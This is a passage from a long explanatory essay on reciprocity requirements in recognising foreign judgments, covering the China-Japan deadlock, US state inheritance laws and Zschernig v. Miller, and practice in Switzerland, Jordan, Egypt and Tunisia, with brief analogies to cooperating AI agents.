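A Berlin court had taken that risk in May 2006. It recognised a ruling by a court in the Chinese city of Wuxi that an arbitration clause was void, and so refused to recognise the award that private arbitrators had made under that clause. The Berlin decision, reproduced in IPRspr, a German collection of cases on private international law, contains no finding that China would reciprocate. The court declined to assume that it would not. According to Kojima, the court reasoned that reciprocity would never arise if each side waited for the other to go first. It expected China to follow as international trade grew.

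China followed seven years later, in November 2013, when the Wuhan court recognised a German insolvency decision and cited the Berlin ruling as proof of reciprocity. In the meantime, a Beijing court had refused to recognise a German judgment because the judgment had been sent to the defendant by post, a method China does not accept. The creditor in that case had cited the Berlin ruling, but the court did not say whether the ruling established reciprocity.

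China Justice Observer's *Germany Refuses to Enforce a Chinese Judgment in 2021* (2022) reports that, despite this exchange, a regional court in Saarbrücken found that reciprocity with China was guaranteed neither in law nor in practice. A single insolvency case was weak evidence of how Chinese courts would treat an ordinary German money judgment.

In a reply to the Saarbrücken court, China Justice Observer argues that China has received few applications to enforce German and other foreign money judgments mainly because creditors do not know that its courts have become more open. This would be a chilling effect, in which parties do not attempt cooperation because they expect the test to be costly or to fail. Its size is hard to establish because creditors who never apply leave no court record. The effect could sustain itself, since few applications lead to few recognitions, which leaves foreign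 courts with little evidence that China reciprocates.

### Singapore, the United States and South Korea

Singapore did not require reciprocity, so its courts did not have to wait for China to act first. In January 2014 they enforced a Suzhou court's judgment in a contract dispute between a Chinese and a Singaporean company. In December 2016, in the Kolmar case, a Nanjing court cited this precedent and enforced a Singapore judgment against a Chinese textile trader.

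A precedent still did not guarantee enforcement. In April 2017 a court in Nanchang refused to enforce a Pennsylvania judgment for lack of reciprocity. Ten weeks later the Wuhan court enforced one from California, citing an American court's recognition of a Chinese judgment. Zhang and Chen report that the applicants in Nanchang had cited the same American case, and that the court did not explain its different conclusion. A court in Fuzhou also refused to enforce an Israeli judgment that year, although Israel had recognised a Chinese one.

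Ignorance of Chinese refusals may have helped South Korea establish reciprocity with China. A Seoul court recognised a Chinese judgment in 1999. Chinese courts refused Korean judgments in 2011 and 2015, but another Korean court recognised a Chinese judgment in 2015. According to China Justice Observer, the Korean judges probably did not know about the refusals. It quotes a Korean professor, Kwang Hyun Suk, who believes they would have refused too if they had known. In 2019 a court in Qingdao confirmed reciprocity with South Korea. The Tokyo judges had investigated more carefully, and their findings prolonged the deadlock.

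### China relaxes the test

In 2015, as part of China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, the Supreme People's Court began to encourage Chinese courts to act first. It suggested that they could do so if the other country had promised reciprocity or the two countries intended to cooperate.

In June 2017 judges from China and South-East Asia went further in the Nanning Statement. Courts could presume reciprocity, as far as their own law allowed, unless the other country had refused their country's judgments for lack of reciprocity. A country with no record would now pass the reciprocity test. This is a limited form of presumed reciprocity, which Tunisian courts also use.

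Elbalti pointed out that Japan would still fail under such a presumption because of the Osaka and Tokyo refusals. The presumption couldn't erase those refusals, just as an agent labelled bad under the standing rule can never become good again. It therefore helped countries that had never dealt with China, but not Japan, which needed help most. Elbalti recommended that Chinese courts look at how Japan treats foreign judgments in general, since Chinese judgments were the only ones known to have failed Japan's reciprocity test since 1983.

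In 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued broader guidance. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), a creditor can establish reciprocity under this guidance by showing that the foreign country's law would allow recognition of a Chinese judgment, that the two countries have reached an understanding, or that one has made a commitment to the other. The first option matters most for private creditors because they can prove it from foreign law without waiting for another case or a diplomatic agreement.

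### A Tokyo company with property in Shanghai

Shanghai International Corporation, a trading company based in Tokyo, ran into debt in 2019 and entered civil rehabilitation, a Japanese procedure for rescuing insolvent businesses. It owned property, shares and five subsidiaries in China, and had seven Chinese creditors. The legal possibility of reciprocity gave it grounds to ask a Shanghai court, in September 2021, to recognise the Japanese procedure and the lawyer supervising it.

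The court agreed two years later. Yu (2024), in *Decoding the Turning Point*, describes its reasoning from the published ruling. The court accepted that China and Japan had refused each other's ordinary judgments, but held that those refusals did not necessarily apply to bankruptcy. It found reciprocity because nothing in Japanese law would prevent a Japanese court from recognising a Chinese bankruptcy ruling. The supervisor still needed separate approval to dispose of Chinese assets in any way that would significantly affect creditors.

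Japan in effect moved first in 2000, when it passed a law on foreign insolvencies that had no reciprocity condition. As with the American uniform acts, a foreign court could check the statute itself, so no Japanese court had to recognise a Chinese bankruptcy first.

Du and Yu (2024), in *Turning Point*, call this the first Japanese judgment that China has recognised, which is true only outside family law. Kiyokawa and Awazu reprint a 1991 decision in which a Beijing court recognised a divorce settlement made in an Osaka court. China later dropped the reciprocity requirement for divorce judgments, so that precedent was little help to commercial creditors.

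The Shanghai court said that its decision did not end the deadlock. Conflict of Laws' *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026) reports 120 cases involving 26 foreign countries and regions by the end of 2025, and none of the eleven cases added in the latest update involves Japan. The deadlock has ended for at least one type of insolvency procedure, but there is no sign that China or Japan has begun enforcing the other's ordinary commercial judgments.

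### How often creditors now succeed

*Softening Reciprocal Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments in China* (Li and Jiang, 2024) examined cases from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Germany, and found that Chinese courts had moved from mostly denying reciprocity to mostly affirming it. Elbalti discusses five decisions from 2013 to 2019 that granted recognition without a treaty and five that refused it. These are selected examples, so they do not show what share of all applicants succeeded. Elbalti also estimated in 2020 that treaties and precedents together covered only 37 of about 200 jurisdictions.

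Recent decisions rely less on precedents. In December 2024 a Beijing court enforced Korean trademark judgments because Korean law would allow recognition of Chinese ones. A Shanghai court has enforced a Singapore judgment based on an understanding between the two countries. Shen (2025) reports in *Court-to-court referrals and reciprocity between Chinese and Singapore courts* that the Suzhou court enforced a Singapore judgment in March 2025, after Singapore had enforced one of the Suzhou court's judgments in 2014.

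The largest recent case concerned a Delaware judgment awarding more than $44 million for securities fraud. Shanghai's Financial Court recognised the judgment in 2024, and the city's High People's Court has since upheld that decision. Han Kun, the law firm that represented the winning side, says this was the first time a Chinese court recognised an American judgment based on legal possibility. It also reports that Chinese courts had previously denied reciprocity with the United States in most cases. The proceedings began in 2019 and took seven years, so creditors may face a long wait even when they no longer need a precedent.

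### Who paid for the first move

In each of these relationships, the first step came from a court or legislature that did not insist on a precedent.

| Country | First move | Chinese recognition that followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Berlin court recognised a Chinese ruling, 2006 | Wuhan, 2013 |
| **Singapore** | Courts enforced a Suzhou judgment, 2014 | Nanjing, 2016 |
| **United States** | Court recognised a Hubei judgment, 2011 | Wuhan, 2017 |
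| **South Korea** | Seoul court recognised a Chinese judgment, 1999 | Qingdao, 2019 |
| **Japan, insolvency only** | Statute dropped reciprocity, 2000 | Shanghai, 2023 |

The gaps partly reflect how long a suitable case took to arise, so they do not measure how willing China was to reciprocate.

The courts that went first lost almost nothing themselves. The losing parties bore the loss: the debtor in Singapore and the party relying on the arbitral award in Berlin. The first mover's country also gave up some bargaining power, and its creditors had no guarantee that the other country would reciprocate. Chinese courts, for example, turned away Korean creditors in 2011 and 2015.

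The waiting hurt private creditors more. Gomi could not collect from the investment in Dalian, and Xia could not collect the damages she had won in Nanjing. Kojima thinks a Japanese court might have refused to enforce Xia's award even with reciprocity, to protect free expression. But Gomi's case was over an ordinary unpaid loan, and the only reason the Chinese courts gave for refusing enforcement was the lack of a treaty or reciprocity.

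## American inheritance laws that tested foreign governments

The Chinese and Japanese courts asked how the other country had treated earlier judgments. Several American states applied a similar test to inheritance. A person living abroad could inherit from someone who died in the state only if Americans could inherit in that person's country. California, Iowa, Montana, Nevada and Oregon all had such laws by 1959. During the Cold War, some judges applying these laws judged the foreign government itself, and in 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that Oregon had intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs.

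### What an heir had to prove

Oregon's law, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), required an heir living abroad to show three things:

1. Americans could inherit in the heir's country on the same terms as its own citizens.
2. Americans could receive payment in the United States from estates in that country.
3. The heir would have the benefit, use or control of the Oregon inheritance without the foreign government confiscating any of it.

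The first two requirements concern how the foreign country treats Americans. The third, which Oregon added in 1951, concerns how the country treats its own citizens, so it is not really a reciprocity condition, and a country that treated American heirs fairly could still fail it.

The heir bore the burden of proof. If the proof failed, the estate passed to any other eligible relative. If there was none, the state took it, which lawyers call escheat.

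Oregon had a reason to dispute reciprocity, because the state could claim the estate if the foreign heirs could not inherit. *Zschernig* began when an Oregon resident whose only heirs were in East Germany died without a will in 1962, and Oregon's State Land Board asked the court for the money. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court had stopped Oregon from taking two other estates, because an 1881 treaty with Serbia protected the right of the dead residents' relatives in Yugoslavia to inherit.

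Oregon could profit from a false rejection, as DupocBot does when it defects against CupodBot. A state whose court wrongly refuses a foreign judgment doesn't keep the money. However, the California Supreme Court held in 1948, in a passage quoted in *Estate of Kraemer*, that escheat was not the main purpose of California's law. Relatives in the United States could also gain from a rejection. The California Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation and Study relating to The Right of Nonresident Aliens to Inherit* (1959) cites a case in which a first cousin in California stood to inherit instead of the dead person's father and two brothers in German-occupied France.

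### The Supreme Court upholds California's rule

California passed its rule in 1941 as an emergency measure. Legislators feared that hostile governments would seize inheritances from California and spend them on war. A reciprocity condition was a poor way to prevent this, because a government can let Americans inherit and still confiscate what its own citizens receive. The Commission points out that California courts found reciprocity with wartime Germany, and with Manchuria when Chinese Communists controlled it. In the Manchurian case, a federal regulation kept the money from leaving the United States.

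The rule reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Clark v. Allen* (1947). A California woman had left everything to Germans after the United States and Germany went to war. The federal government had taken over the Germans' rights under wartime law, so it argued against her relatives in California that the Germans could inherit. In similar cases, federal officials tried to prove that Germany let Americans inherit, because the government would collect the money if they succeeded.

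A 1923 treaty with Germany protected the Germans' right to inherit the land, but the Court held that it did not cover personal property left by an American. California's rule therefore applied to the rest of the estate, and the Court upheld it. The Court called the objection that California was intruding on foreign policy "farfetched", since the rule would have only "some incidental or indirect effect in foreign countries". It looked at the wording of the statute, not at how judges applied it.

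### How heirs proved reciprocity

The California Supreme Court's *Estate of Larkin* (1966) shows how much evidence an heir might need. Two Californians had left property worth about $55,000 in total to people in the Soviet Union, and California claimed both estates.

The written law was ambiguous. A 1922 article of Soviet law listed the areas where the government could restrict foreigners' rights, such as their choice of profession. Inheritance was not on the list, so the heirs argued that foreigners could inherit on the same terms as Soviet citizens. Harold Berman of Harvard and John Hazard of Columbia, both experts on Soviet law, agreed. Two Soviet jurists gave the same opinion in the California courtroom, and a third gave it in written testimony. The state's expert disagreed, but acknowledged that most experts did not share his view.

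The heirs also called American witnesses who had received their inheritances. One had received $8,600 from her brother's estate. Another had inherited half of a six-room house, bought her brother's half and was renting out the house. The state called one American heir, Alexander Grant, who had inherited half of his mother's property but could not sell it because his brother had moved in. Grant's Soviet lawyers had written several times to ask whether he wanted his brother evicted.

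The state admitted that it could find no case in which the Soviet Union had denied an American equal inheritance rights. The court found that reciprocity existed. By then, a Soviet code that took effect in 1962 also expressly gave foreigners the same civil capacity as Soviet citizens. Berman testified that the code only spelled out the existing rule.

Official letters were cheaper than experts, but courts treated them inconsistently. One California court accepted an ambassador's statement as conclusive. Oregon's Supreme Court accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador after considering the US government's attitude towards the Polish government at the time. In another case, it gave little weight to statements by Czechoslovak officials, partly because their government wanted the money, a sensible reason for doubt that also applied to Poland.

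### Different answers about the same country

California courts had to decide whether a country reciprocated on the date when the person died. The Commission lists five findings about Germany that appeal courts upheld:

| Date in question | Did Germany reciprocate? |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Yes |
| January 1944 | No |
| March 1945 | Yes |
| April 1945 | No |
| November 1946 | Yes |

German law is unlikely to have changed back and forth like this. Until 1957, California treated the content of foreign law as a question of fact. An appeals court had to accept a trial judge's finding if substantial evidence supported it, even if the court thought the finding was wrong. Each finding applied only to that case, so the next heir had to start again.

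California also changed who bore the burden of proof, placing it on the heir in 1941, on the heir's opponents in 1945 and on the heir again in 1947. The last case in the table, *Estate of Reihs*, fell under the 1945 version. The trial court ruled for the German heirs because their opponent had failed to prove that Germany did not reciprocate. The heirs might have lost on the same evidence if they had borne the burden of proof.

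California and Oregon also disagreed about Nazi Germany. In 1951 a California appeal court upheld a finding of reciprocity, based on expert testimony and on how German officials had handled estates in practice. The court suggested that Hitler might have let Americans inherit because it was "shrewd business". Two years later, Oregon's Supreme Court held that Americans had no right to inherit in Nazi Germany because Hitler could override its statutes.

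The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. California's law tested whether Americans could inherit in Germany on the same terms as Germans, who lived under the same dictator. The Oregon law then in question compared Americans' rights in Germany with Germans' rights in Oregon.

Two California rulings on the Soviet Union disagreed, and a difference in the law's wording does not explain why. In *Estate of Gogabashvele* (1961), an appeal court held that a Communist country could not grant a "right" to inherit in the American sense. *Larkin* rejected that reasoning in 1966.

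### From conduct to character

The inquiry in *Gogabashvele* strayed far from whether an American could inherit from a Soviet citizen. According to a law review note that the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, the court discussed the Communist Party's power, the lack of independent judges, Stalin's crimes and demonstrations outside the American embassy in Moscow. It also compared a Soviet jurist's reading of the 1922 article to Humpty Dumpty's use of words.

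In *Larkin*, the state argued that no amount of evidence about Soviet practice could be enough, because Soviet legal theory did not recognise natural rights. The California Supreme Court replied that California would fail the same test, since its legislature could abolish inheritance. The state also argued that the Soviet government could withdraw Americans' rights at any time. The court answered that any country might change its law, and that California could stop Soviet citizens from inheriting if the Soviet Union did so.

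A government's character can still be relevant as evidence, because a statute means less in a country where officials ignore statutes. The court in *Larkin* doubted that it would accept inheritance rights that depended on official whim, but it checked whether they did by looking at what had happened to American heirs.

Oregon's Supreme Court did not accept official practice as sufficient evidence of reciprocity in a case involving Bulgarian heirs. Bulgaria's national bank regularly granted the licences required to send money abroad, but the court held that this was not enough because the bank could have refused. Montana's Supreme Court had found reciprocity with Denmark in 1945 from official practice alone, although no Danish statute or decision settled the matter. An AI agent would be applying a test similar to Oregon's if it rejected a partner with a perfect record because it distrusted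 the company that built that partner.

Some judges hardly pretended to apply a legal test. One in Pennsylvania called himself "a bigoted anti-Communist". A lawyer asked a California judge to hear argument on the law, and the judge answered, "No, I won't send any money to Russia."

### Why the Supreme Court stepped in

In *Zschernig*, Oregon's courts had let the East German heirs take the land under the 1923 treaty but not the personal property. The Supreme Court reversed the second ruling. Justice William Douglas, who had also written *Clark*, explained that *Clark* had seemed to involve only a routine reading of foreign laws. Since then, state judges had begun to ask whether foreign diplomats were telling the truth and whether rights under a Communist government were real. Douglas thought these inquiries affected foreign relations, which the Constitution leaves to the federal government,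 "in a persistent and subtle way". Bulgaria had already complained to the State Department about its citizens' difficulties in collecting American inheritances.

The problem affected all three of Oregon's requirements. Even the first, which seems to require only comparing laws, had led Oregon's judges to ask whether a foreign government belonged to the "family of nations".

The Justice Department had told the Court that Oregon's law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations in this case. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, replied that the division of power between the states and the nation could not depend on the State Department's views from day to day. They would have struck down all three requirements as written and overruled *Clark* where it conflicted.

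Justice John Harlan agreed that the heirs should win, but only because he read the 1923 treaty as covering personal property too. He thought the constitutional ruling rested on speculation, because nobody had shown that a judge's insults had harmed foreign relations, and Bulgaria's complaint seemed to be about the laws themselves. The heirs conceded that Oregon could have barred everyone living abroad from inheriting, so Harlan saw little reason for a foreign government to object if Oregon made an exception for countries that let Americans inherit.

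Harlan's most persuasive argument was that a state entitled to demand reciprocity must also be able to check that it exists in practice. If courts could read only the foreign statute, a government could satisfy them with a law that it never applied. Harlan added that American courts judge foreign legal systems in other cases. The 1962 uniform act on foreign judgments, for example, requires them to refuse judgments from countries without impartial courts. Justice Byron White largely agreed with Harlan about the Constitution but not about the treaty, so he would have let Oregon's decision stand.

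*Larkin* partly supports Harlan, because California's judges examined Soviet practice closely without passing judgment on the Soviet government. But they had to overturn the approach in *Gogabashvele* to do it. Oregon's confiscation requirement also made it harder for judges to show restraint, because an heir could meet it only with evidence of how the foreign government treated its own people.

### Small estates and long waits

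Even heirs with a good case could find it too expensive to prove. The California Law Revision Commission reported that many inheritances were too small to justify the cost of proving reciprocity. Most estates that reached Soviet heirs were worth between a few hundred dollars and about $3,500. American lawyers typically took 25% to 30%, and Berman charged $500 for each day he testified, which was a seventh of a $3,500 inheritance.

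Nobody seems to have counted the heirs who gave up or settled for a small share. Some people asked Berman for advice on whether to leave anything to Soviet relatives. Heirs who persisted could wait years. Magdalena Chichernea died in Los Angeles in April 1958 and left her property to relatives in Romania. California claimed the estate, and the California Supreme Court did not decide the case until 1967.

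The Commission had recommended in 1959 that California drop the reciprocity condition. It preferred a version of New York's approach, in which a court held the money if the heir was unlikely to benefit from it. Under the Commission's plan, the heir would have five years to claim the money by showing that the obstacle was gone. More distant relatives could claim it during the next five years, and then the state would take it. This would have protected heirs from an immediate loss, but it would not have stopped judges from assessing foreign governments. New York's judges also made hostile remarks about Communist countries when they withheld money.

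California repealed its condition in 1974. *Zschernig* is still binding, but the Supreme Court has made little use of it. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, mainly because the law conflicted with the president's foreign policy. The dissent pointed out that the Court had not relied on *Zschernig* since deciding it. A federal appeals court relied on it in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) to strike down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue insurers.

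The Court also left *Clark* in place, so a state may still be able to require reciprocity if its judges only compare laws. The five states that require reciprocity for foreign judgments still make such comparisons.

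## Countries that repealed, kept or presumed reciprocity

Most reciprocity conditions cause less trouble than those in China and Oregon did. *Reciprocity and the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* (Elbalti, 2017) examined recent practice and concluded that reciprocity had become a "toothless principle". Courts had relaxed the test so far that creditors could normally pass it by showing that the other country's courts were likely to recognise local judgments. Elbalti expected serious trouble only for judgments from countries with very restrictive laws of their own. Some of these countries enforce no foreign judgments without a treaty, and others retry every foreign case, as France did at the time of *Hilton*.

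Japan's record supports this. By 2020, only Chinese judgments were known to have failed its relaxed test, and Elbalti found that Japanese courts had accepted judgments from South Korea, Germany and Mexico, which also have reciprocity conditions. Two countries with such conditions could easily have each waited for the other to recognise a judgment first. In 1987 a court in Nagoya avoided this by finding it "highly probable" that West Germany would recognise Japanese judgments, although most German scholars thought otherwise. The Chinese exception also fits Elbalti's account, because Chinese courts at the time almost never enforced a foreign commercial judgment without a treaty.

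A record of court decisions leaves out creditors who never sued. Cambodia's reciprocity condition is reputed to be the main obstacle to enforcing foreign judgments there, yet no Cambodian court has interpreted it. Conflict of Laws' *Reciprocity in the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2025) summarises an article by Eszter Papp and Nobumichi Teramura, who found no legal obstacle to enforcing a Singapore money judgment in Cambodia. If the condition's reputation keeps creditors from suing, it deters enforcement even if no court refuses a judgment.

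### Europe's liberal laws

Many countries have moved towards enforcing foreign judgments more freely. Bonomi (2019), in *New challenges in the context of recognition and enforcement of judgments*, describes the national laws of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland as very liberal. France has evidently changed its practice since *Hilton*. Bonomi lists Austria, China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Moldova, Russia and Turkey as countries that still require reciprocity.

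Germany appears on both lists. A country can keep the reciprocity condition and still enforce most of the foreign judgments that reach its courts, as Elbalti's argument would predict, so a liberal reputation doesn't prove that a country has repealed the condition. Guides by the law firm Baker McKenzie report that Spain and Switzerland are willing to enforce foreign judgments without a treaty. That doesn't prove repeal either, because Japan does the same and still tests for reciprocity.

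Bonomi explains the liberal laws on the ground that a party who lost in a court with proper authority, after a fair hearing of both sides that nobody corrupted, should not get a second chance just because the winner has to collect abroad. A second trial could also produce a contradictory judgment. On this view, the interests at stake are those of the parties, not the two countries, so the foreign country's behaviour is irrelevant. Chief Justice Fuller made much the same argument in his dissent in *Hilton*.

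Switzerland removed its reciprocity condition for bankrupt banks first and for other companies later. Since September 2011, its financial regulator has been able to recognise foreign insolvency measures against banks without requiring reciprocity. The condition still applied to other bankruptcies in 2015, when the Swiss Federal Supreme Court published a decision that Jakob (2015) describes in *Recognition of Foreign Bankruptcy and the Requirement of Reciprocity*.

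A Rotterdam company that went bankrupt in 2012 had a claim against a company in the Swiss canton of Zug. The Dutch administrator asked the Zug courts to recognise the bankruptcy, but they refused because they thought Dutch law did not provide reciprocity. The Netherlands has no procedure for formally recognising a foreign bankruptcy, and a foreign administrator has to compete with other creditors there. But a foreign administrator can sue in Dutch courts and pursue the bankrupt company's assets directly, which Swiss law does not allow without formal recognition.

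The Federal Supreme Court reversed the decision. It compared how much help each country gives foreign administrators and concluded that they are probably often better off in the Netherlands than in Switzerland. It also cited the European trend towards abolishing reciprocity and the new Swiss rule for banks as reasons to be lenient where reciprocity was still required. The Zug courts had made a mistake like CliqueBot's, rejecting a willing counterpart because its rules looked different from their own.

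### Who loses when the condition is not met

A common objection to reciprocity conditions is that they make private people suffer for a government's policy. *No reciprocity for Swiss and German judgments in Jordan* (Anthimos, 2020) describes two 2020 rulings by Jordan's highest court that show how little connection those people may have with the policy.

In the first case, a Jordanian woman had won maintenance from her Jordanian husband in Stuttgart. A Jordanian court declared the German judgments enforceable in 2009, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and the highest court upheld the reversal in February 2020. Jordan thus stopped one of its citizens from collecting money from another because of what its courts believed about German courts. In the second case, a Romanian woman had won maintenance and guardianship of her child from her Jordanian husband in Zurich. Jordan's highest court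 refused to recognise the Swiss judgments, although two lower courts had accepted them.

The way the courts gathered evidence was also questionable. In the German case, the appeal court told the wife to prove that German law allowed recognition of Jordanian judgments, then decided against her based on a letter from the Ministry of Justice, which a litigant may find hard to challenge. In the Swiss case, the highest court objected that the appeal court had neither examined reciprocity nor written to the ministry. The husband said he had evidence that Swiss courts reject Jordanian judgments, but the appeal court had not let him present it. Since Bonomi lists Switzerland among the liberal countries, this may well have been a false rejection.

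Critics also object that reciprocity conditions seldom make other countries change, and Coyle's research supports this. Neither Jordanian ruling gave Germany or Switzerland much reason to act, because the losses fell on two women in family disputes, who could not lobby a government as San Francisco's policyholders had.

Another complaint is that the results are unpredictable. Mondaq's undated guide *Recognition and Enforcement of a Judgement Obtained in a Foreign Jurisdiction* describes how creditors in Bulgaria struggled to prove reciprocity and could not be sure what the requirement covered. The unpredictability is easier to see in Egypt, where the same court has repeatedly applied the same article of the code.

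### Egypt's missing treaties

Article 296 of Egypt's procedural code lets courts enforce foreign judgments on the same conditions that the other country's law sets for Egyptian ones. Egypt's Supreme Court has long said that this requires legislative reciprocity, which is shown by the other country's written law and doesn't require a treaty. Judges must check for reciprocity even if neither party raises it. Mondaq's *Conditions for the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments in Egypt* describes an earlier case in which the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's refusal to enforce a judgment because there was no treaty.

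In June 2025 it did nearly the opposite, in a case Elbalti (2025) describes in *Reciprocity and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments in Egypt*. A Quebec divorce judgment had ordered one party to pay the other a sum with interest. An Egyptian court of appeal enforced it, reasoning that a foreign judgment is valid as long as no Egyptian court has issued an enforceable judgment in the same dispute. The debtor replied that nobody had identified a Canadian law under which Egyptian judgments could be enforced.

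This was a good objection, since the court of appeal had not looked at Quebec's law. The Supreme Court could have sent the case back for that reason alone. It repeated that Egyptian law requires only legislative reciprocity, not a treaty, but then overturned the decision because the court of appeal had not determined whether Egypt and Canada had a treaty.

The next case makes it harder to read the earlier ruling charitably, as saying only that courts should check for a treaty before applying Egypt's ordinary rules, which a treaty overrides. Two Egyptian courts had enforced a California money judgment, refusing only the 10% interest. *Refusal to Enforce in Egypt of a Californian (U.S.) Judgment* (Elbalti, 2026) reports that they had found legislative reciprocity in California's code of civil procedure, apparently after comparing its requirements with Egypt's. In January 2026 a different panel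 of the Supreme Court overturned the result, again because nobody had determined whether there was a treaty. If the panel had only wanted the judges to check for a treaty first, it could have said that their comparison would be enough if they found none.

The two lower Egyptian courts cited articles from California's version of the 2005 uniform act, a kind of statute that American states adopted partly for foreign judges to read. Both courts accepted the statute as sufficient evidence of reciprocity, but this did not help the creditor because the Supreme Court required a different kind of evidence.

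Elbalti's two articles, together with Conflict of Laws' *Egyptian Supreme Court Enforces Italian Judgment* (2026), show how the Supreme Court has dealt with reciprocity over the years:

| Year | Judgment from | What the court did about reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Yemen | Accepted it after comparing the two countries' laws |
| 1993 | California | Did not examine it, but refused recognition on other grounds |
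| 2003 | New Jersey | Did not examine it, but refused enforcement on other grounds |
| 2011 | Palestine | Accepted it after comparing laws |
| 2015 | Palestine | Used reasoning that depended on a treaty |
| 2020 | Palestine | Accepted it after comparing laws |
| 2025 | Quebec | Overturned enforcement because nobody had looked for a treaty |
| January 2026 | California | Overturned enforcement for the same reason |
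| February 2026 | Italy | Repeated that no treaty was necessary, then applied one |

The Palestinian cases show unpredictability most clearly, because the court went from accepting reciprocity to relying on treaties and back again within nine years.

The Italian case does not settle whether Egypt's Supreme Court now requires reciprocity, although it looks like a return to the older approach. A correspondent in Italy had won unpaid salary from a press institution in Cairo. An Egyptian court of appeal refused to enforce the judgment, partly because it thought the employer had no place of residence in Italy. The Supreme Court sided with the journalist in February 2026, three weeks after the California ruling. Egypt and Italy have a treaty on judgments, so the journalist would have passed a reciprocity test in any case.

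Egypt has treaties with only a minority of countries, most of them Arab. Elbalti estimates that Egypt will refuse judgments from about 88% of the world's countries if the court keeps requiring a treaty. Quebec does not require reciprocity at all, so the problem in this case came from the court applying the test. The 2017 survey had instead identified restrictive countries of origin as the main remaining problem. Elbalti now writes that reciprocity "can still strike hard" when courts apply it carelessly.

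A treaty requirement also weakens the argument that reciprocity encourages other countries to change their laws. Quebec could not meet Egypt's requirement by changing its own law, because a treaty also needs Egypt's agreement. Similarly, a foreign country could not satisfy South Africa's insolvency act just by changing its own law.

### Which Canada?

Under legislative reciprocity, a judge reads the other country's law on foreign judgments. This is harder when the country is Canada, which has several systems of law on the subject. Quebec has a detailed code, while the other provinces follow the common law, where most of the rules come from judicial decisions. Elbalti points out that Egypt's Supreme Court gave no guidance on which of these an Egyptian judge should read.

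The court could look only at Quebec, where the judgment came from. Egypt's lower courts did this in the American case when they examined California's law rather than the United States as a whole. Or the court could accept Canada if any province enforces Egyptian judgments, so a Quebec creditor might benefit from Ontario's law. It would then have to decide, as the Arizona Supreme Court did, whether judicial decisions count as "legislative" reciprocity.

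Assessing the particular province rather than Canada as a whole seems best, because judges in Quebec decide how Quebec treats Egyptian judgments. An AI agent similarly has to choose whether to assess another agent or the company behind it. Two agents from one company can run on the same model but have different instructions about sharing, so the company's reputation may be a poor guide to either of them.

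Even after finding the right law, a judge has to decide how similar the two countries' conditions for enforcement must be, since no country enforces every foreign judgment. Tang (2021), in *Chinese Court Enforces Singaporean Judgment based on De Jure Reciprocity*, considers several tests and finds problems with each.

A judge can test for reciprocity by imagining the same case in reverse. In the Quebec divorce, the judge would ask whether a Quebec court would enforce an Egyptian order for the same kind of payment. A Shanghai court used this method in 2021 for a Singapore judgment. Tang objects that reciprocity would then exist between two countries in some cases and not in others, although it is supposed to describe their relationship as a whole. That may be less of a defect than it seems, because the creditor in Egypt needs to know how Quebec treats orders like this one and learns very little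 from how it treats, say, libel awards.

The judge can instead ask whether the two countries' laws set comparable conditions. Applied literally, this test penalises a country for being more generous, because a law without a reciprocity condition differs from one that has it. Egyptian courts avoided this problem in older decisions by asking only whether the two sets of requirements were broadly similar.

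A third test accepts any country whose law makes enforcement no harder than the judge's own law does. Quebec would probably pass, since it has no reciprocity condition. But suppose two countries each require a precedent and neither has one. Their conditions are equally strict, so each would pass this test in the other's courts, even though neither would enforce the other's judgments.

Tang adds that foreign judges often have discretion, and that a statute does not show how they will use it. The Nigerian deadline in *Ejeh v. Ali* raised the same problem. Legislative reciprocity is easier to prove than a precedent and available much sooner, but it often leaves the judge unsure how the foreign court would rule.

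### Tunisia reverses the burden

Tunisia also kept its reciprocity condition. Article 11 of its 1998 code on private international law forbids enforcement if the other country does not observe reciprocity. The code does not specify who must prove this or what happens if nobody can. In March 2014 Tunisia's highest court ruled that, where there is no treaty, reciprocity is a question of fact and courts must presume it exists. The party who denies it must supply the evidence.

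If the Quebec creditor had gone to Tunis instead of Cairo, the debtor would have had to show that Quebec rejects Tunisian judgments. The debtor would probably have failed, because Quebec's law does not require reciprocity, and the creditor would have won on this point without proving anything about Canadian law. The court would have had to decide which province's law counted only if the debtor raised the issue.

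The presumption of reciprocity matters most when two countries have had little contact. A Tunisian court does not treat the lack of a precedent as a reason to refuse, whereas Chinese courts once treated it as proof against the creditor. Chinese courts have since moved towards the Tunisian approach, as Elbalti points out in recommending it to Egypt.

Presuming reciprocity will sometimes allow enforcement of a judgment from a country that would not have reciprocated, and the debtor may not be able to afford research into foreign law. It still makes sense to put the risk of missing evidence on the debtor, because the debtor already owes the money under a court's decision and Tunisian law sets other conditions besides reciprocity.

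### The case for keeping the condition

Conflict of Laws notes that some scholars still firmly defend reciprocity as a legitimate requirement, and the American Law Institute proposed it for the United States. The best argument for it is still that a country gives up bargaining power by enforcing all foreign judgments.

In the 2026 article, Elbalti, a critic of strict reciprocity tests, uses a version of this argument against Egypt, warning that countries with reciprocity conditions may start refusing Egyptian judgments if Egypt's Supreme Court does not reconsider. The warning is credible only because some countries have kept the condition. But it also shows how one refusal can lead to others. A foreign judge could now cite the Quebec and California rulings against an Egyptian creditor, much as the Tokyo courts used the refusal of Gomi's claim as a reason to rule against Xia.

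Tunisia's version shows that a country can threaten to refuse judgments from countries proven not to reciprocate without also refusing those from countries whose practice is unknown. This answers part of the supporters' argument. Refusing judgments from a jurisdiction like Quebec, which already enforces foreign judgments without requiring reciprocity, does nothing to change other countries' behaviour.

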